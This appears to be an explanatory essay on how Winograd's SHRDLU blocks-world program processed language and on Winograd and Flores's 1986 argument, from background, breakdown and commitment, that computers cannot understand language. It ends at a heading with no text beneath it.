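# Winograd and Flores on why computers cannot understand language, and Winograd's turn away from SHRDLU

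## How SHRDLU handled a sentence

Terry Winograd is an American computer scientist who wrote SHRDLU, one of the best-known early artificial intelligence programs, as a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He worked on it from 1968 to 1970 and named it after a run of keys on the Linotype typesetting machine. A person typed English sentences on a teletype. The program answered questions and obeyed commands about a simulated table of toy blocks, while a screen showed the blocks moving. Winograd later went to Stanford University, where he met Fernando Flores.

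Flores, an engineer, was finance minister under Chile's president Salvador Allende. After the military coup of September 1973, the new regime imprisoned him for three years, and he read a great deal of philosophy in prison. He then went into exile in California, took a research post in Stanford's computer science department, and later earned a doctorate at Berkeley, where his advisers included the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle.

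*Understanding Computers and Cognition*, which Winograd and Flores published in 1986, is about the design of computer technology. Its most disputed claim is that computers cannot understand language as people do, because understanding depends on a background of shared practices and on the commitments speakers make. The claim was harder to dismiss as another philosopher's attack on artificial intelligence because Winograd had written SHRDLU, the program that seemed to show the opposite. The book's argument applies to SHRDLU too. How well it fits depends on what the program did with a sentence, which Winograd documented in unusual detail.

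### A world small enough to describe

Winograd's project began from the failure of machine translation. Through the 1950s and early 1960s the American government paid for a great deal of research on it, most of it built on dictionaries and rules for reordering words, and in 1966 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences judged that the effort had not worked. In his thesis, *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (1971), Winograd wrote that every project had run into the same problem: "the computer didn't know what it was talking about." In an example that is still cited, councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration "because they feared violence". Here "they" means the councilmen, but if the ending is changed to "because they advocated revolution", it means the women. A translator working into French has to choose a masculine or a feminine pronoun,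 and because grammar doesn't help, the choice depends on knowing how city councils behave.

No programmer could enter everything a person knows about city councils, let alone about the rest of life. Winograd therefore used a micro-world, a small artificial domain whose objects and relations the programmer specifies in advance. His contained a one-armed toy robot, a table, a box, and some blocks and pyramids. In *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, a 1973 chapter, Winograd explained that he chose this small subject to study general questions about how people use language to talk about objects and events, not to develop a real robot. In his thesis, he went further and claimed that the language programs did not depend on any special subject matter. That claim assumed the method would scale, and the demonstration could not settle whether it would.

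SHRDLU represented the table as a list of assertions. `(IS B1 BLOCK)` records that the object B1 is a block, `(COLOR-OF B1 RED)` that it is red, and `(SUPPORT B1 B2)` that it holds up the object B2. Other entries gave coordinates or recorded that one past event had caused another. The program consulted this symbolic description rather than a picture of the scene. Winograd had picked the description's categories because the robot's tasks called for them.

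The description was complete for colour, shape, size and place, so the program could check statements about them. When the person typed that five blocks had been to the left of the box at an earlier moment, the program replied that there had been only four and listed them. Ownership was the only property Winograd had left blank, so when the person typed "the blue pyramid is mine", the program had nothing to check the sentence against and stored it as true.

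### Grammar, dictionary and planner

Most theories of language at the time stated their rules as fixed formulas, like those of logic or algebra, that a separate mechanism applies. Winograd wrote nearly everything as procedures, which are pieces of program that include the steps for applying the rules.

Winograd wrote SHRDLU's grammar in PROGRAMMAR, a language he created. Following the linguist Michael Halliday, he built the analysis around units that carry meaning, such as the noun group (which describes an object) and the clause (which describes a relation or an event). Each type of unit had its own program, which searched the sentence for a unit of that type. The word "and" also had a program. When the parser reached "and" in "the giraffe ate the apples and peaches", this program looked for another unit like the one the parser had just finished. In "the giraffe ate the apples and drank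 the vodka", that first attempt fails, and the program has to try a larger unit. Winograd thought this also explained why nobody asks "Whom did you see Ed and?", because the program has nothing to work on after "and".

Dictionary entries were also small programs. The entry for "cube" required an object that the database listed as a block and as equidimensional. The entry for "contain" used rough category labels attached to the nouns to choose between two meanings, having something inside (a box contains a pyramid) and having something as a part (a stack contains a cube). The program used the same labels to answer "can the table pick up blocks?". Picking up requires an animate subject and "table" was labeled INANIMATE, so the program printed "no" without checking the scene.

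The last component made plans. It used part of PLANNER, a programming language that Carl Hewitt had designed at MIT, in which a programmer states a goal and the system tries to reach it by setting up smaller goals. To clear the top of an object X, the program checked whether X supported anything. If it did, the program got rid of that thing and checked again, and once nothing was left it recorded that X had a clear top. The procedure for grasping worked along similar lines. Suppose the arm holds B2 and the person asks for B1. The program checks that B1 is something the arm can move and that the arm does not hold it already. It then finds B2 in the way, and the goals pile up:

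- grasp B1
  - get rid of B2
    - put B2 on the table
      - put B2 at a particular free spot
        - move the hand to the matching coordinates

Only the last of these moves anything. The rest are reasons for it, which the program used later in the dialogue.

### From a phrase to five goals

Take the phrase "a red cube which supports a pyramid". The noun-group program accepts "a" as the determiner, "red" as an adjective and "cube" as the noun. What follows, "which supports a pyramid", is a clause serving as a qualifier of "cube", and inside it the parser finds a second noun group, "a pyramid". As the pieces take shape, the semantic routines for each type of unit call up the word definitions and assemble a PLANNER program from them. It has five goals:

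1. `(IS ?X1 BLOCK)`: pick something that the database lists as a block, and call it X1.
2. `(COLOR-OF ?X1 RED)`: check that X1 is red.
3. `(EQUIDIMENSIONAL ?X1)`: check that X1 has equal sides.
4. `(IS ?X2 PYRAMID)`: pick a pyramid, and call it X2.
5. `(SUPPORT ?X1 ?X2)`: check that the first object holds up the second.

"Cube" has become goals 1 and 3, with "red" between them. The qualifying clause has become goals 4 and 5.

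The planner takes the goals in order. With the sample assertions quoted earlier, it can pick B1 at the first goal and confirm at the second that B1 is red. If the database also lists B1 as equidimensional, the third goal succeeds. If B2 is a pyramid, the planner might pick it at the fourth goal, then find `(SUPPORT B1 B2)` in the database at the fifth, so B1 fits the phrase. If it had picked a pyramid standing somewhere else, the fifth goal would have failed, and the planner would have backed up to its latest choice and tried the next pyramid. Once it ran out of pyramids, it would have returned to the first goal and tried another block. The programmer doesn't write this search, because PLANNER backs up automatically whenever a goal fails.

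Small changes in the English produce small changes in the program. For "which supports three pyramids", the planner has to find three objects that pass goals 4 and 5. For "which supports no pyramids", it has to fail to find one. "Which supports every pyramid" becomes a double negative, requiring that there be no pyramid that X1 does not support. For "which supports the pyramid", SHRDLU has already identified the pyramid the speaker means and puts that object's name in the goal.

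SHRDLU can also use the five goals in other ways. In a command, they find the object to move, and in a question, they find the object to report on. In a statement, they become part of a procedure stored for later use. If X1 is already fixed when the planner starts, the goals test whether that particular object fits the description.

### What the dialogue adds

This machinery can interpret a phrase with "a" in it without using the context. But much of ordinary English depends on context, and Winograd designed the published dialogue of 44 numbered lines largely to show sentences that do.

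In line 2 the person types "grasp the pyramid", and the program replies that it does not understand which pyramid the person means, because the scene has three. In line 5 the person asks what "the pyramid" is supported by, and the program answers that it is the box. It can now tell which pyramid is meant because its answer to line 4, a list of what the box contains, had just mentioned the blue one. The dictionary entry for "the" is a procedure that looks for one particular object fitting the description, partly by checking what the conversation has mentioned and when. "One" has a similar routine, so after a question about "a large block", the program takes "a small one" to mean a small block.

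The command in line 34, "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box", shows the components working together. It could mean that a blue pyramid sitting on a block should go into the box, or that the blue pyramid should go onto a block that is in the box. The parser first proposes "the blue pyramid on the block" as a noun group. Before it reads further, a semantic routine searches the database for such a pyramid, because "the" calls for an actual object, and finds none. The parser then falls back to "the blue pyramid" and reads "on the block in the box" as the destination. An observer sees only the reply "OK". A program that finished parsing before it checked the database would have had no grounds for choosing between the readings. Winograd considered this interplay the most important part of the design.

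The most lifelike stretch is a run of "why" questions in lines 25 to 29. The person asks why the program picked up a green pyramid while stacking some blocks on request. The program replies that it did so to get rid of the pyramid. As the person keeps asking why, it answers that it wanted to clean off the red cube, then to put that cube on a large green cube, then to stack up the three blocks named in the request, and finally "because you asked me to". Each answer comes from the record of goals. The program finds the goal in question, goes up one level to the goal that called it, and puts that into English. For "how" questions, it goes down to the subgoals instead. Winograd's comment beside these lines, that the system has "some understanding of its own motives", is generous, because the program only had a log of which procedure had called which. That log was enough to answer questions about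 its own actions on the table.

### An utterance as a program

SHRDLU's design was based on a general view of meaning, usually called procedural semantics, in which the meaning of an utterance is the procedure it sets off in the hearer. On this view, a speaker is a sort of programmer. Winograd added that the programming is indirect, because an intelligent hearer may do something quite different from what the speaker intended, depending on what the hearer knows, wants and expects of the speaker. SHRDLU implemented a simple version of this view by turning each sentence into PLANNER instructions and running them.

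Statements fit the view less obviously than commands do, but the dialogue includes an example. The person types that he owns all blocks that are not red, but owns nothing that supports a pyramid. The program writes itself new procedures for working out ownership, rather than adding a list of possessions to its database. When the person then asks whether he owns the box, the program runs these procedures and prints "no", because the box contains a pyramid and anything that contains a pyramid also supports it.

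In these years Winograd already thought that words lacked tidy definitions. He wrote that people sort their experience in ways that are neither consistent nor complete, that nobody can say exactly where "stool" ends and "bench" begins, and that the meaning of a concept depends on its connections with all the others. He thought procedures could capture those connections where logical formulas could not. Since nobody could prove anything about meanings of this kind, the only justification for a model would be how well it worked.

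In *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (1974), given in Tokyo that March, Winograd proposed an everyday test of understanding, which was to hold a conversation and see whether the responses are appropriate. A person has understood a question if they answer it sensibly, even without knowing the right answer. They have understood a request if they carry it out or try to, and a fact if they later do something that depends on knowing it. SHRDLU met all three conditions within its small world, meeting the third when it used what it had been told about ownership.

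Winograd recognized the weakness of the test in the same lecture. ELIZA, a program by Joseph Weizenbaum, imitated a psychiatrist by matching patterns. Given "I am very lonely", it asked how long the person had been very lonely, and given "I am therefore I think", it would ask how long the person had been therefore they think. If a sentence contained "mother", even a prince's mother, ELIZA asked to hear more about the family. Winograd warned that "we often read into a program's behavior our own ideas of what it understands." So a good response is evidence of understanding only if one also knows how the program produced it. This is why he followed the dialogue with a long account of how SHRDLU worked. By that standard, SHRDLU does far better than ELIZA, because its answers about the blocks depended on the state of the blocks.

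### Limits in the demonstration

The dialogue also contains a failure that Winograd chose to leave in. When the person asks whether a block can support a pyramid, the program answers yes because it has found an example on the table. When the person asks "can a pyramid support a pyramid?", it answers "I don't know". The person next tells it to stack up two pyramids, and it tries, fails, and replies that it can't.

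A child who had just failed to balance one pyramid on another could answer the earlier question. SHRDLU could not, because its inability to stack them was built into its procedures for action, and Winograd noted beside the line that the program "has no way of looking into the details of its programs". Knowledge written as procedures is quick and flexible for doing things, but SHRDLU could only run a procedure, not read it and draw a general conclusion from it. This limit is hard to see in its answers to "why" questions, because those answers drew on a record of what the program had done, and no such record existed for what it could never do.

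By 1974 Winograd had identified more shortcomings in SHRDLU. It could not handle hypothetical statements, accepted only a narrow range of new facts, and could not talk about acts of speech. He was more troubled by how little it modelled the person at the keyboard. Suppose somebody says that he dropped a bottle of Coke on the table "and it broke". Most people will guess that the bottle broke. If he has just asked where the toolbox is, "it" means the table, because people don't use tools to mend Coke bottles. If he has asked for the furniture polish, "it" means the bottle, and the table needs attention because of the spill. A listener gets this right by working out what the speaker wants. SHRDLU had one crude rule for doing so. If the person could already have answered a question from his own earlier sentences, the program assumed that he meant something else. Winograd said that such rules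 "touch only the tiniest bit of the relevant knowledge."

Winograd wrote in the 1973 chapter that the dialogue makes no use of specially included patterns. He gave a less flattering account in *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd* (Winograd, 1991), conducted by Arthur Norberg for the Charles Babbage Institute. He had worked through the dialogue "very carefully", "line by line". A question close in form and content to one in the script would probably get an answer, he said, and any other question had "some probability" of getting one. Nobody had tried to make the program good enough for a stranger who wanted to move blocks around, because the pressure was to have something to demonstrate. He spoke of "Potemkin villages" and thought the whole field had suffered from this pressure.

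The two accounts are compatible. The closing "thank you", which gets "you're welcome!", went through special parsing for idioms, but the grammar and the planner were general mechanisms. But Winograd had tested and repaired them against those lines, so the transcript is good evidence of how SHRDLU worked, but not of how often it would have worked for someone else. Dave McDonald, Winograd's first research student at MIT, writes on the website *SHRDLU resurrection* that in the rush before the thesis defence, Winograd patched the running program directly and never copied the changes back into his source code. His students kept a saved copy of the patched program and used it whenever they could, but it gradually stopped working as MIT's operating system changed.

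## Meaning as listening, background and commitment

In SHRDLU's procedural semantics, the programmer decided in advance what each word would contribute to the meaning of a sentence. In their book, Winograd and Flores gave up the idea that this contribution is fixed. They held that a hearer's *listening*, or active interpretation of what someone says, helps fix its meaning. People listen from a *background* of shared practices, concerns and assumptions that they can never fully spell out. Speakers also play a part, because they usually take on a commitment by saying something.

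### Words that stand for things

Winograd and Flores opposed a view they called the rationalistic tradition, which treats thinking and language as the manipulation of representations of facts about the world. On this view, words stand for objects, properties and relations. A sentence combines words to state a fact, and it is true if the world is that way. Understanding is then a kind of decoding, in which a hearer who knows the words and the grammar recovers the fact. Thomas Gordon, a German researcher in AI and law, similarly writes in *Artificial Intelligence* (1992) that on this view words denote things whatever the context. In a passage from their book, reproduced in the blog post *Winograd and Flores wrote this in 1984. Have things changed much?* (2017), Winograd and Flores blame this view for computers that treat knowledge as a stock of facts and communication as the transfer of information.

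Few people in AI held the view in such a simple form. Claire O'Malley of the Open University complained in *Book Reviews* that Winograd and Flores had caricatured AI work on language "to the extent of creating a straw man". Her complaint had some basis, since Winograd had already written in his 1973 chapter that speakers rely on an intelligent hearer to fill in what they leave out. But the book also rejects a more careful version of the view, in which a sentence has a complete literal meaning and context only adjusts it.

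### Water in the eggplant

The book's best-known example is a short exchange in which one person asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and another says yes. The first person looks, sees none and asks where it is. The second replies that it is in the cells of the eggplant.

Nothing in the reply is false, but anyone who wanted a drink would think it a bad answer or a joke. One could say that the "yes" was true but unhelpful. The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's made this argument about a refrigerator where the only water is in the celery, calling "yes" technically correct but ludicrous as a response. This view keeps literal meaning intact and treats the problem as one of helpfulness.

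Narrowing the definition of "water" in such questions to liquid in a container doesn't solve the problem either. It suits the thirsty person, but someone who has found a puddle on the kitchen floor and suspects a leak would count a pool under the bottom shelf and not a sealed bottle. Someone studying how long vegetables stay moist would want to hear about the eggplant. What counts as water depends on why the person is asking, even when the wording of the question is the same.

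Winograd and Flores made the same point using the question of whether pigs can have wings, in a passage reproduced on Wikiquote's *Terry Winograd* page. If someone asks this seriously, a philosopher might hesitate because genetic engineering might make it possible, or might dispute whether a winged animal would still be a pig. Neither response helps, because the person has some reason for asking and a good answer has to address that reason.

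John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, was unimpressed by the book but liked the refrigerator question. In *Winograd's vagueness*, McCarthy (1986) said he would have defended the rationalistic view if Winograd had bothered to present some of the attack on it. He admitted that some of the book's examples caused problems for AI's existing formal methods. He proposed better ones, especially non-monotonic reasoning, in which a system draws a default conclusion and withdraws it when it learns more. For example, the system might assume that the asker is thirsty, then drop that assumption if someone mentions a puddle.

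The example shows that the literal truth of "there is water in the refrigerator" does not settle whether "yes" was the right answer, but it doesn't rule out McCarthy's remedy. To show that no formal description could supply what is missing, Winograd and Flores needed an argument that the background can never be written out in full, and they took that argument from two German philosophers.

### Background and breakdown

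Hermeneutics began as the art of interpreting legal and religious texts from distant times and cultures. Hans-Georg Gadamer, one of its main twentieth-century theorists, denied that readers could set aside all their assumptions and then see what a text really means, because without assumptions they would find no meaning in it. He called these inherited assumptions prejudices, without implying that they were errors. Winograd and Flores adopted this view and held that people need prejudices to have any background from which to interpret. They also borrowed his word "horizon" for the purposes and understanding into which a question fits. In the refrigerator case, two people who share a kitchen usually share enough of a horizon that neither needs to mention drinking.

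Martin Heidegger, who influenced Gadamer, had extended interpretation from texts to the whole of life. Kant had called it a scandal that no philosopher could prove the existence of a world outside the mind. Heidegger replied that the scandal was that philosophers kept trying to prove it. Their proofs began by separating a thinking subject from the objects it thinks about, but he thought people acting in the world do not start from that separation.

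His standard example is hammering. A practised carpenter drives a nail without consulting a mental description of the hammer, and hardly notices the hammer itself. If the head works loose, the carpenter stops and looks, and the hammer becomes an object with properties, such as a weight and a faulty joint. Winograd and Flores called such an interruption a *breakdown*. It makes part of the background noticeable. The reply about the eggplant causes a breakdown in a conversation, because until then neither person had any reason to think about what counted as water.

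On this account, people form explicit representations mostly when something has gone wrong, and even then they describe only the part they have noticed. Winograd and Flores concluded that "our implicit beliefs and assumptions cannot all be made explicit." O'Malley could not tell whether they meant that this was logically impossible or only impractical. Gadamer's argument supports the first reading, because anyone who writes down their assumptions relies on further assumptions while doing so, and the list is never finished. But this doesn't mean that any particular assumption must be left out, or that those left out will matter to the task.

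### Language as something people do together

The philosophers explain where an interpretation comes from. Humberto Maturana, a Chilean biologist, described how two people's interpretations come to fit each other. He denied that the nervous system holds a map of its surroundings. An outside event can trigger a change in an organism, but the organism's own structure determines what the change is. An animal's behaviour comes to suit its environment through a long history of interaction. Two animals that keep interacting also change each other, until their behaviour meshes. Maturana called this process structural coupling, and he called the area of shared behaviour it produces a consensual domain.

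For Maturana, language belongs to such a domain. Words orient the hearer and coordinate what people do, but they don't transmit anything from one person to another. Winograd and Flores repeated the point in *On understanding computers and cognition*, their 1987 reply to reviewers. According to notes on that reply, they wrote that language evokes an understanding, or "listening", which also depends on what the hearer already understands. A reader can accept this much without accepting the biology. Even if brains contain representations, a sentence might still work by prompting a hearer who already knows most of what is needed.

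The last ingredient is the theory of speech acts, which Winograd (1987), in *A Language/Action Perspective on the Design of Cooperative Work*, sets out briefly. The philosopher J. L. Austin had pointed out that some utterances do things rather than describe them. "I pronounce you husband and wife" can be appropriate or out of place, but it is not true or false in any simple sense. John Searle then sorted speech acts by their point:

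- Assertives commit the speaker to something's being the case.
- Directives try to get the hearer to do something, and include questions as well as commands.
- Commissives commit the speaker to a future action.
- Declarations bring about what they state, as in a marriage ceremony.
- Expressives convey a feeling or attitude, as apologies do.

Words alone rarely show which speech act someone has performed. "It's time for lunch" may be a statement or an instruction, depending on who says it to whom. "A dollar" is a promise if it answers "Can you give me anything?" By O'Malley's account, Winograd and Flores faulted speech act theorists for still trying to list the conditions for each act independently of context. They held that speaker and listener make the act together, and that both take on commitments by doing so.

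In a passage excerpted in *Creativity And Commitment*, a set of notes on the book, Winograd and Flores wrote that even the ability to utter a true statement depends on the potential for commitment. On this view, a person who answers "yes" to the refrigerator question becomes answerable for there being water that will serve the asker's purpose. The eggplant does contain water, but not in a form that serves that purpose.

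### One request from start to finish

Flores had worked out a pattern he called the conversation for action, in which one person asks another to do something. For example, a nurse might ask the hospital pharmacy to send a drug to the ward by noon. The request has *conditions of satisfaction*, the terms that must be met for it to count as fulfilled. In this case, the right drug must reach the ward by noon.

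| Move | What it does | Who is answerable for what |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse makes the request | Proposes the conditions of satisfaction | The pharmacist owes a reply but has promised nothing |
| The pharmacist promises | Accepts the conditions | The pharmacist has to meet them |
| Or the pharmacist offers two o'clock instead | Proposes new conditions | Nobody owes the drug yet, and the nurse has to accept, cancel or make another offer |
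| Or the pharmacist refuses | Ends the conversation | Neither owes the other anything further |
| After a promise, the pharmacist reports that the drug is there | Asserts that the conditions hold | The pharmacist answers for the report, and the nurse has to judge it |
| The nurse accepts the report | Closes the conversation with the request satisfied | The pharmacist has kept the promise |
| Or the nurse rejects the report | Returns the conversation to the promise | The pharmacist still has to meet the conditions |

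Either person can also back out before the end. The conversation is then complete, in that neither is waiting for the other, but the request has not been met. Winograd compared the scheme to a dance and said it was not a model of what either person is thinking. The scheme also leaves out the work itself, such as fetching the drug and carrying it upstairs, which happens outside the conversation.

Many of the moves are silent. A manager doesn't ask each employee every morning to come to work, because "you're hired" set up a standing request. On a hospital ward, a doctor writes a treatment on a form and assumes the nurse has accepted unless the nurse objects. The nurse reports completion on another form, and the doctor accepts the report by reviewing the records at the next visit. People understand these silences as promises and acceptances because they know how the ward works.

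The conditions of satisfaction also "exist in the listening", as Winograd wrote, so two people can each believe they have agreed and still differ about the terms. If a doctor tells a nurse to give a patient some of a drug, the nurse may need to ask how much, and whether to give it now or with the morning medicines. Such questions can never make the request completely precise, but it only has to be precise enough for this nurse and this doctor.

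### The Coordinator

Flores and his colleagues turned the scheme into a commercial product, The Coordinator, which Action Technologies sold for IBM-compatible personal computers. It handled messages as electronic mail does, but a user who wanted to start a conversation for action first chose "Request" or "Offer" from a menu. For a request, the user entered an addressee, a short description of the action and, under the prompt "What is your request?", the text itself. The user could then add up to three dates, for a reply, for completion and for a reminder.

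The program did not interpret the text. A request could consist of the single word "Noon?" if the two people often had lunch together. The program determined which replies made sense using only the user's declaration that the message was a request, the dates and the record of earlier moves. The recipient's menu offered "Promise", "Counter-offer", "Decline" and "Report-completion", the last for recipients who had already done what was asked. Once the recipient had promised, "Decline" disappeared, and a recipient who wanted to back out had to choose "Cancel", with or without a new promise. Users could also call up lists of their promises, their requests and the conversations waiting for them.

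If a user of The Coordinator chose "Promise", the program wrote "I promise to do as you request", which the user could send unchanged. Although the program had composed the sentence, the user was making the promise, and a colleague would hold the user responsible if the work didn't get done. The program kept a record of people's commitments without making any itself. Winograd presented it as a system based on a theory of language "without attempting to program 'understanding'".

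O'Malley thought the design went against the book's philosophy. If people normally notice their speech acts only when something breaks down, software that makes them label each one forces them to think about something they would otherwise just do. Winograd answered in the 1987 paper, without giving figures, that users didn't experience the labelling as an extra job because choosing from a menu replaced typing part of the message.

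Other critics complained that The Coordinator had strengthened hierarchical control in offices, as the writer Evgeny Morozov recalled in *The AI We Deserve* (2024), a *Boston Review* forum. Morozov himself objected that its designers still thought of human activity in terms of reaching defined goals. In the same forum, Winograd replied that Morozov had missed the point. He granted that the marketing had promised efficiency, but said that the philosophy behind the product was about human relationships and treated commitment as the basis of language. The program was meant to encourage people to recognize and express their commitments openly, and so to build what he called a "culture of commitment".

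That defends the program's purpose but mostly doesn't answer the complaint about its effects. A junior employee sees "Decline" on the menu whoever sent the request, but turning down a manager may be risky. Winograd had noted in 1987 that the scheme doesn't deal with the consequences of people's moves, and whether a promise is freely given depends largely on those consequences.

### What keeps listening in check

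If meaning depends on listening, a listener may seem free to make an utterance mean anything. The pharmacist could take "by noon" to mean "when convenient", deliver the drug at five and claim to have kept the promise.

Winograd and Flores argued that listeners don't invent or choose their backgrounds. People grow into a tradition and change it by taking part. In a hospital, training and daily routine have settled what "by noon" means, and a pharmacist who takes it to mean something else has misunderstood. Maturana, in *Biology of Language*, similarly describes science as a domain of statements that a community accepts because they have passed a shared procedure.

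The other reply was that commitments have consequences. The nurse can reject the pharmacist's report, and the two then have to sort out what they had agreed. In O'Malley's summary, Winograd and Flores held that language needs no objective standard of meaning as long as breakdowns are infrequent and both sides are ready to start a dialogue when one occurs. They defined understanding as a commitment to carry on a dialogue in which new distinctions can emerge.

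Winograd's 1987 paper includes an example of such repair at work. The researcher Kaasbøll studied a Norwegian hospital ward where every day nurses compared several sets of papers recording the same medicines. On one fairly quiet day this took almost four hours. At most thirty minutes of that was effective paperwork, and delays and interruptions took up much of the rest. Even in those thirty minutes, the nurses mostly had short conversations prompted by the papers, in which they settled the facts when two records disagreed or remembered a test that someone had forgotten. An analyst looking only at the flow of information would have seen needless copying.

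O'Malley accepted that language requires a shared background, but insisted that "at some point and in some way language has to refer to the world." The example of the ward supports her. Two nurses can agree about which drug a child received and both be wrong, and the child's lungs will respond to the drug that was actually given. Winograd and Flores could answer that the mistake would eventually show up as a breakdown, perhaps in a lung test, but that breakdown would come from a fact that did not depend on anyone's interpretation. Shared practice and commitment explain why a listener can't take words to mean just anything, but they don't remove the need for some account of how words connect with things.

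Gordon raised a different difficulty. If words have no fixed meaning apart from a situation, neither does "intelligence", so Winograd and Flores can't define it and then conclude that machines lack it. He thought they had slipped back into the tradition they rejected. They had said in their preface that they wanted to dissolve questions such as "Can computers understand language?" rather than solve them, yet their answer in the book is still no. They could use their account of commitment to defend that answer without defining intelligence, by asking whether a computer could ever be answerable for what it says.

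## Why the book concludes that computers cannot understand

Winograd had given up on SHRDLU before he met Flores, and his reasons at that point were technical. He thought the program represented knowledge too crudely, and he spent several years looking for a better way to represent it. The book's argument that computers cannot understand language is partly his explanation of why that search could not succeed.

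### After SHRDLU

In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill gave Britain's Science Research Council a pessimistic report on AI that counted SHRDLU among the few hopeful signs. About a year later, Winograd had stopped working on SHRDLU and started another program based on different principles. In *Natural Language Understanding Systems Within the AI Paradigm*, Wilks (1974) found this strange because nobody had shown that SHRDLU was fundamentally wrong. He partly blamed fashion, and repeated a professor's joking remark that AI researchers became enthusiastic about somebody's work every year or two, and had no more reason for losing interest than for gaining it.

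But Wilks easily found technical weaknesses in SHRDLU. Its definition of "pick up" was a procedure for lifting a toy block, which doesn't help with a sentence about someone who picks up his bags and runs for a train. He doubted that its dictionary could let "block" also mean an obstruction or a mental inhibition. He also pointed out that its reasoning was strictly deductive. If soldiers fire at some women and "several" fall, readers infer that "several" refers to the women, because people who are shot tend to fall. Strict deduction can't reach that conclusion, because people who are shot don't always fall.

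In the revised survey, Wilks (1976) added that he could find only one clearly ambiguous word, "contain", in the whole program. He blamed ambiguous words for the failure of machine translation. SHRDLU had therefore mostly avoided the problem that Winograd started from. Wilks still thought SHRDLU was a fine piece of research and acknowledged that nobody had proved it could not be extended.

In his 1974 lectures, Winograd said that the main problem facing the field was how to represent knowledge. He illustrated this with STUDENT, Daniel Bobrow's program for solving school algebra problems by turning sentences into equations. STUDENT treated "the number of customers Tom gets" as a single unit. If the question was then how many people bought things from Tom, the program could not connect the two phrases, because it had no representation of customers or buying.

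The natural remedy was a richer representation, and the fourth lecture sketched one based on frames. A frame is a data structure for a typical object or situation, with slots for details and default values for any that nobody has mentioned. A frame for a birthday party, for example, would let a program assume there is a cake. Winograd and Bobrow developed similar ideas into KRL (Knowledge Representation Language), which they described in 1977. In KRL, a programmer could describe a thing by comparing it with typical cases, and from more than one point of view, so the same event could be described as both a visit and a journey.

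This was looser than SHRDLU's dictionary, which defined a cube only as a block with equal sides. But somebody still had to write the typical cases and choose the points of view. This was hard to reconcile with Winograd's existing belief that the meaning of a concept depends on its connections with all the others. If so, a programmer can't finish defining one concept and then move on to the next.

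Hubert Dreyfus had been making this kind of argument against AI since the 1960s. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that people don't recognize things by checking a list of separate, neutral traits. The notes of a melody get their values from being heard as part of the melody. A hazy layer on an apple looks like dust to someone who thinks the apple is wax, and like moisture to someone who thinks it is fresh. On Dreyfus's account, the right entry for the "surface" slot in a frame depends on what one already takes the object to be.

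Winograd later wrote that his conversations with Dreyfus had influenced a "complete shift of research direction", and Vendelø (2002) took this remark as the starting point for *An Interview with Terry A. Winograd*. In the interview, Winograd recalled that he first heard of Flores when the Chilean biologist Francisco Varela asked him at a meeting how Flores was, although Flores had a post in Winograd's own department. Flores gave Winograd a book on the philosophy of science, and their talks about it led to a paper, which grew into a monograph and then into the 1986 book.

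In between, Winograd published *What does it mean to understand language* (1980). The title reopened a question he had answered briskly in Tokyo six years earlier. He told Vendelø that for about five years he had no label for what he did. He had left AI and wasn't a philosopher, and graduate students in computer science could hardly build careers on reading Heidegger with Flores. He eventually settled in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design computers for them.

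### The argument from blindness

Winograd and Flores gave two arguments against the idea that computers understand language. One turns on what they called blindness, the inability of a system to deal with anything outside the distinctions built into its representation. It can be set out like this:

1. A programmer decides which objects, properties and relations a program can represent, and the program can deal with the world only in those terms.
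2. People interpret language from a background that nobody can fully spell out, and when the unexpected happens they can draw distinctions they had not drawn before.
3. So no set of distinctions fixed in advance can take the place of the background.
4. So a program that works from such a set does not understand language.

People suffer from this blindness too. In passages quoted in *Creativity And Commitment*, Winograd and Flores wrote that anyone who analyses a situation into objects and properties loses sight of whatever those terms leave out, and that reflective thought is impossible without this loss. But a person was already involved in the situation before analysing it and can go back to it when the analysis fails, whereas a program has only the analysis.

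In their chapter on computation and language, they applied the argument to both SHRDLU and DOCTOR, the version of ELIZA that played a psychiatrist. SHRDLU's blocks world is obviously limited. DOCTOR seems able to talk about anything in human life, but the patterns it matches contain even fewer distinctions. If a user types "I am swallowing poison", DOCTOR responds with a question about how long the user has been swallowing poison, because its author had anticipated sentences beginning "I am" but not that one might report an emergency.

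Winograd and Flores found "a permanent structure of blindness" in both SHRDLU, which could reason about its blocks, and DOCTOR, which could not reason at all. They argued that more deductive power would not help, because the problem lies in how programmers fix representations at the outset. They extended this criticism to systems that reason with frames, which in effect included Winograd's own work of the 1970s.

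The argument fits SHRDLU well. For a child, failing to stack one pyramid on another would be a useful breakdown. The child would look at the lower pyramid's point and perhaps start sorting toys by whether they have flat tops. SHRDLU formed no new distinction when it failed at the same task.

SHRDLU could learn new words. Wilks mentions "steeple", which the person defines during the dialogue as a stack containing two green cubes and a pyramid. SHRDLU could then build a steeple on request. But every part of the definition was already in its vocabulary, so "steeple" was only a shorter name for something it could already represent.

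### The argument from commitment

The other argument starts from what people do when they speak:

1. To say something is normally to take on a commitment, to which other people can hold the speaker.
2. Only someone whom others can treat as responsible can take on a commitment.
3. A computer cannot be responsible in this way, though it can convey the commitments of its designers.
4. So a computer cannot take part in human conversation, even if everything it prints is true.

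The third step in Winograd and Flores's argument is that "A computer can never enter into a commitment". They regarded the ability to enter into commitments as an essential part of being human.

SHRDLU's most frequent reply was "OK". A person who says "OK" to a request is promising to do the job or reporting that it is done, and whoever asked has a right to complain if it isn't. If SHRDLU had printed "OK" without moving the blue pyramid, reproaching the program would have been pointless, though the user might have gone to Winograd, who had written it and could fix it. The same applies to "because you asked me to", its last answer to the "why" questions. A person who says this acknowledges a request and may feel bound by it, but SHRDLU gave this answer because it had reached the top of its list of goals.

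The blindness argument depends on how a program is built, so a machine built differently might escape it. But the commitment argument would apply to SHRDLU even if the program had never misread a sentence and could discuss city councils as easily as blocks, because better answers could not have made it responsible for what it said.

That makes the commitment argument harder to refute by building something, but it also leaves room to doubt that the argument is about understanding. Someone who overhears a stranger's telephone call on a train can understand every word without committing to anything. Small children understand "the stove is hot" well before anyone would hold them to a promise. Winograd and Flores could reply that what matters, in their terms, is the potential for commitment. The eavesdropper is able to join a conversation and answer for what they say, and the child is developing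 that ability.

Their definition of understanding supports this reply because it makes understanding a kind of commitment. But a critic need not accept the definition. Someone who thinks understanding is different from being responsible can agree that SHRDLU made no commitments and still ask whether it understood the request.

### Can a machine acquire what nobody can write down?

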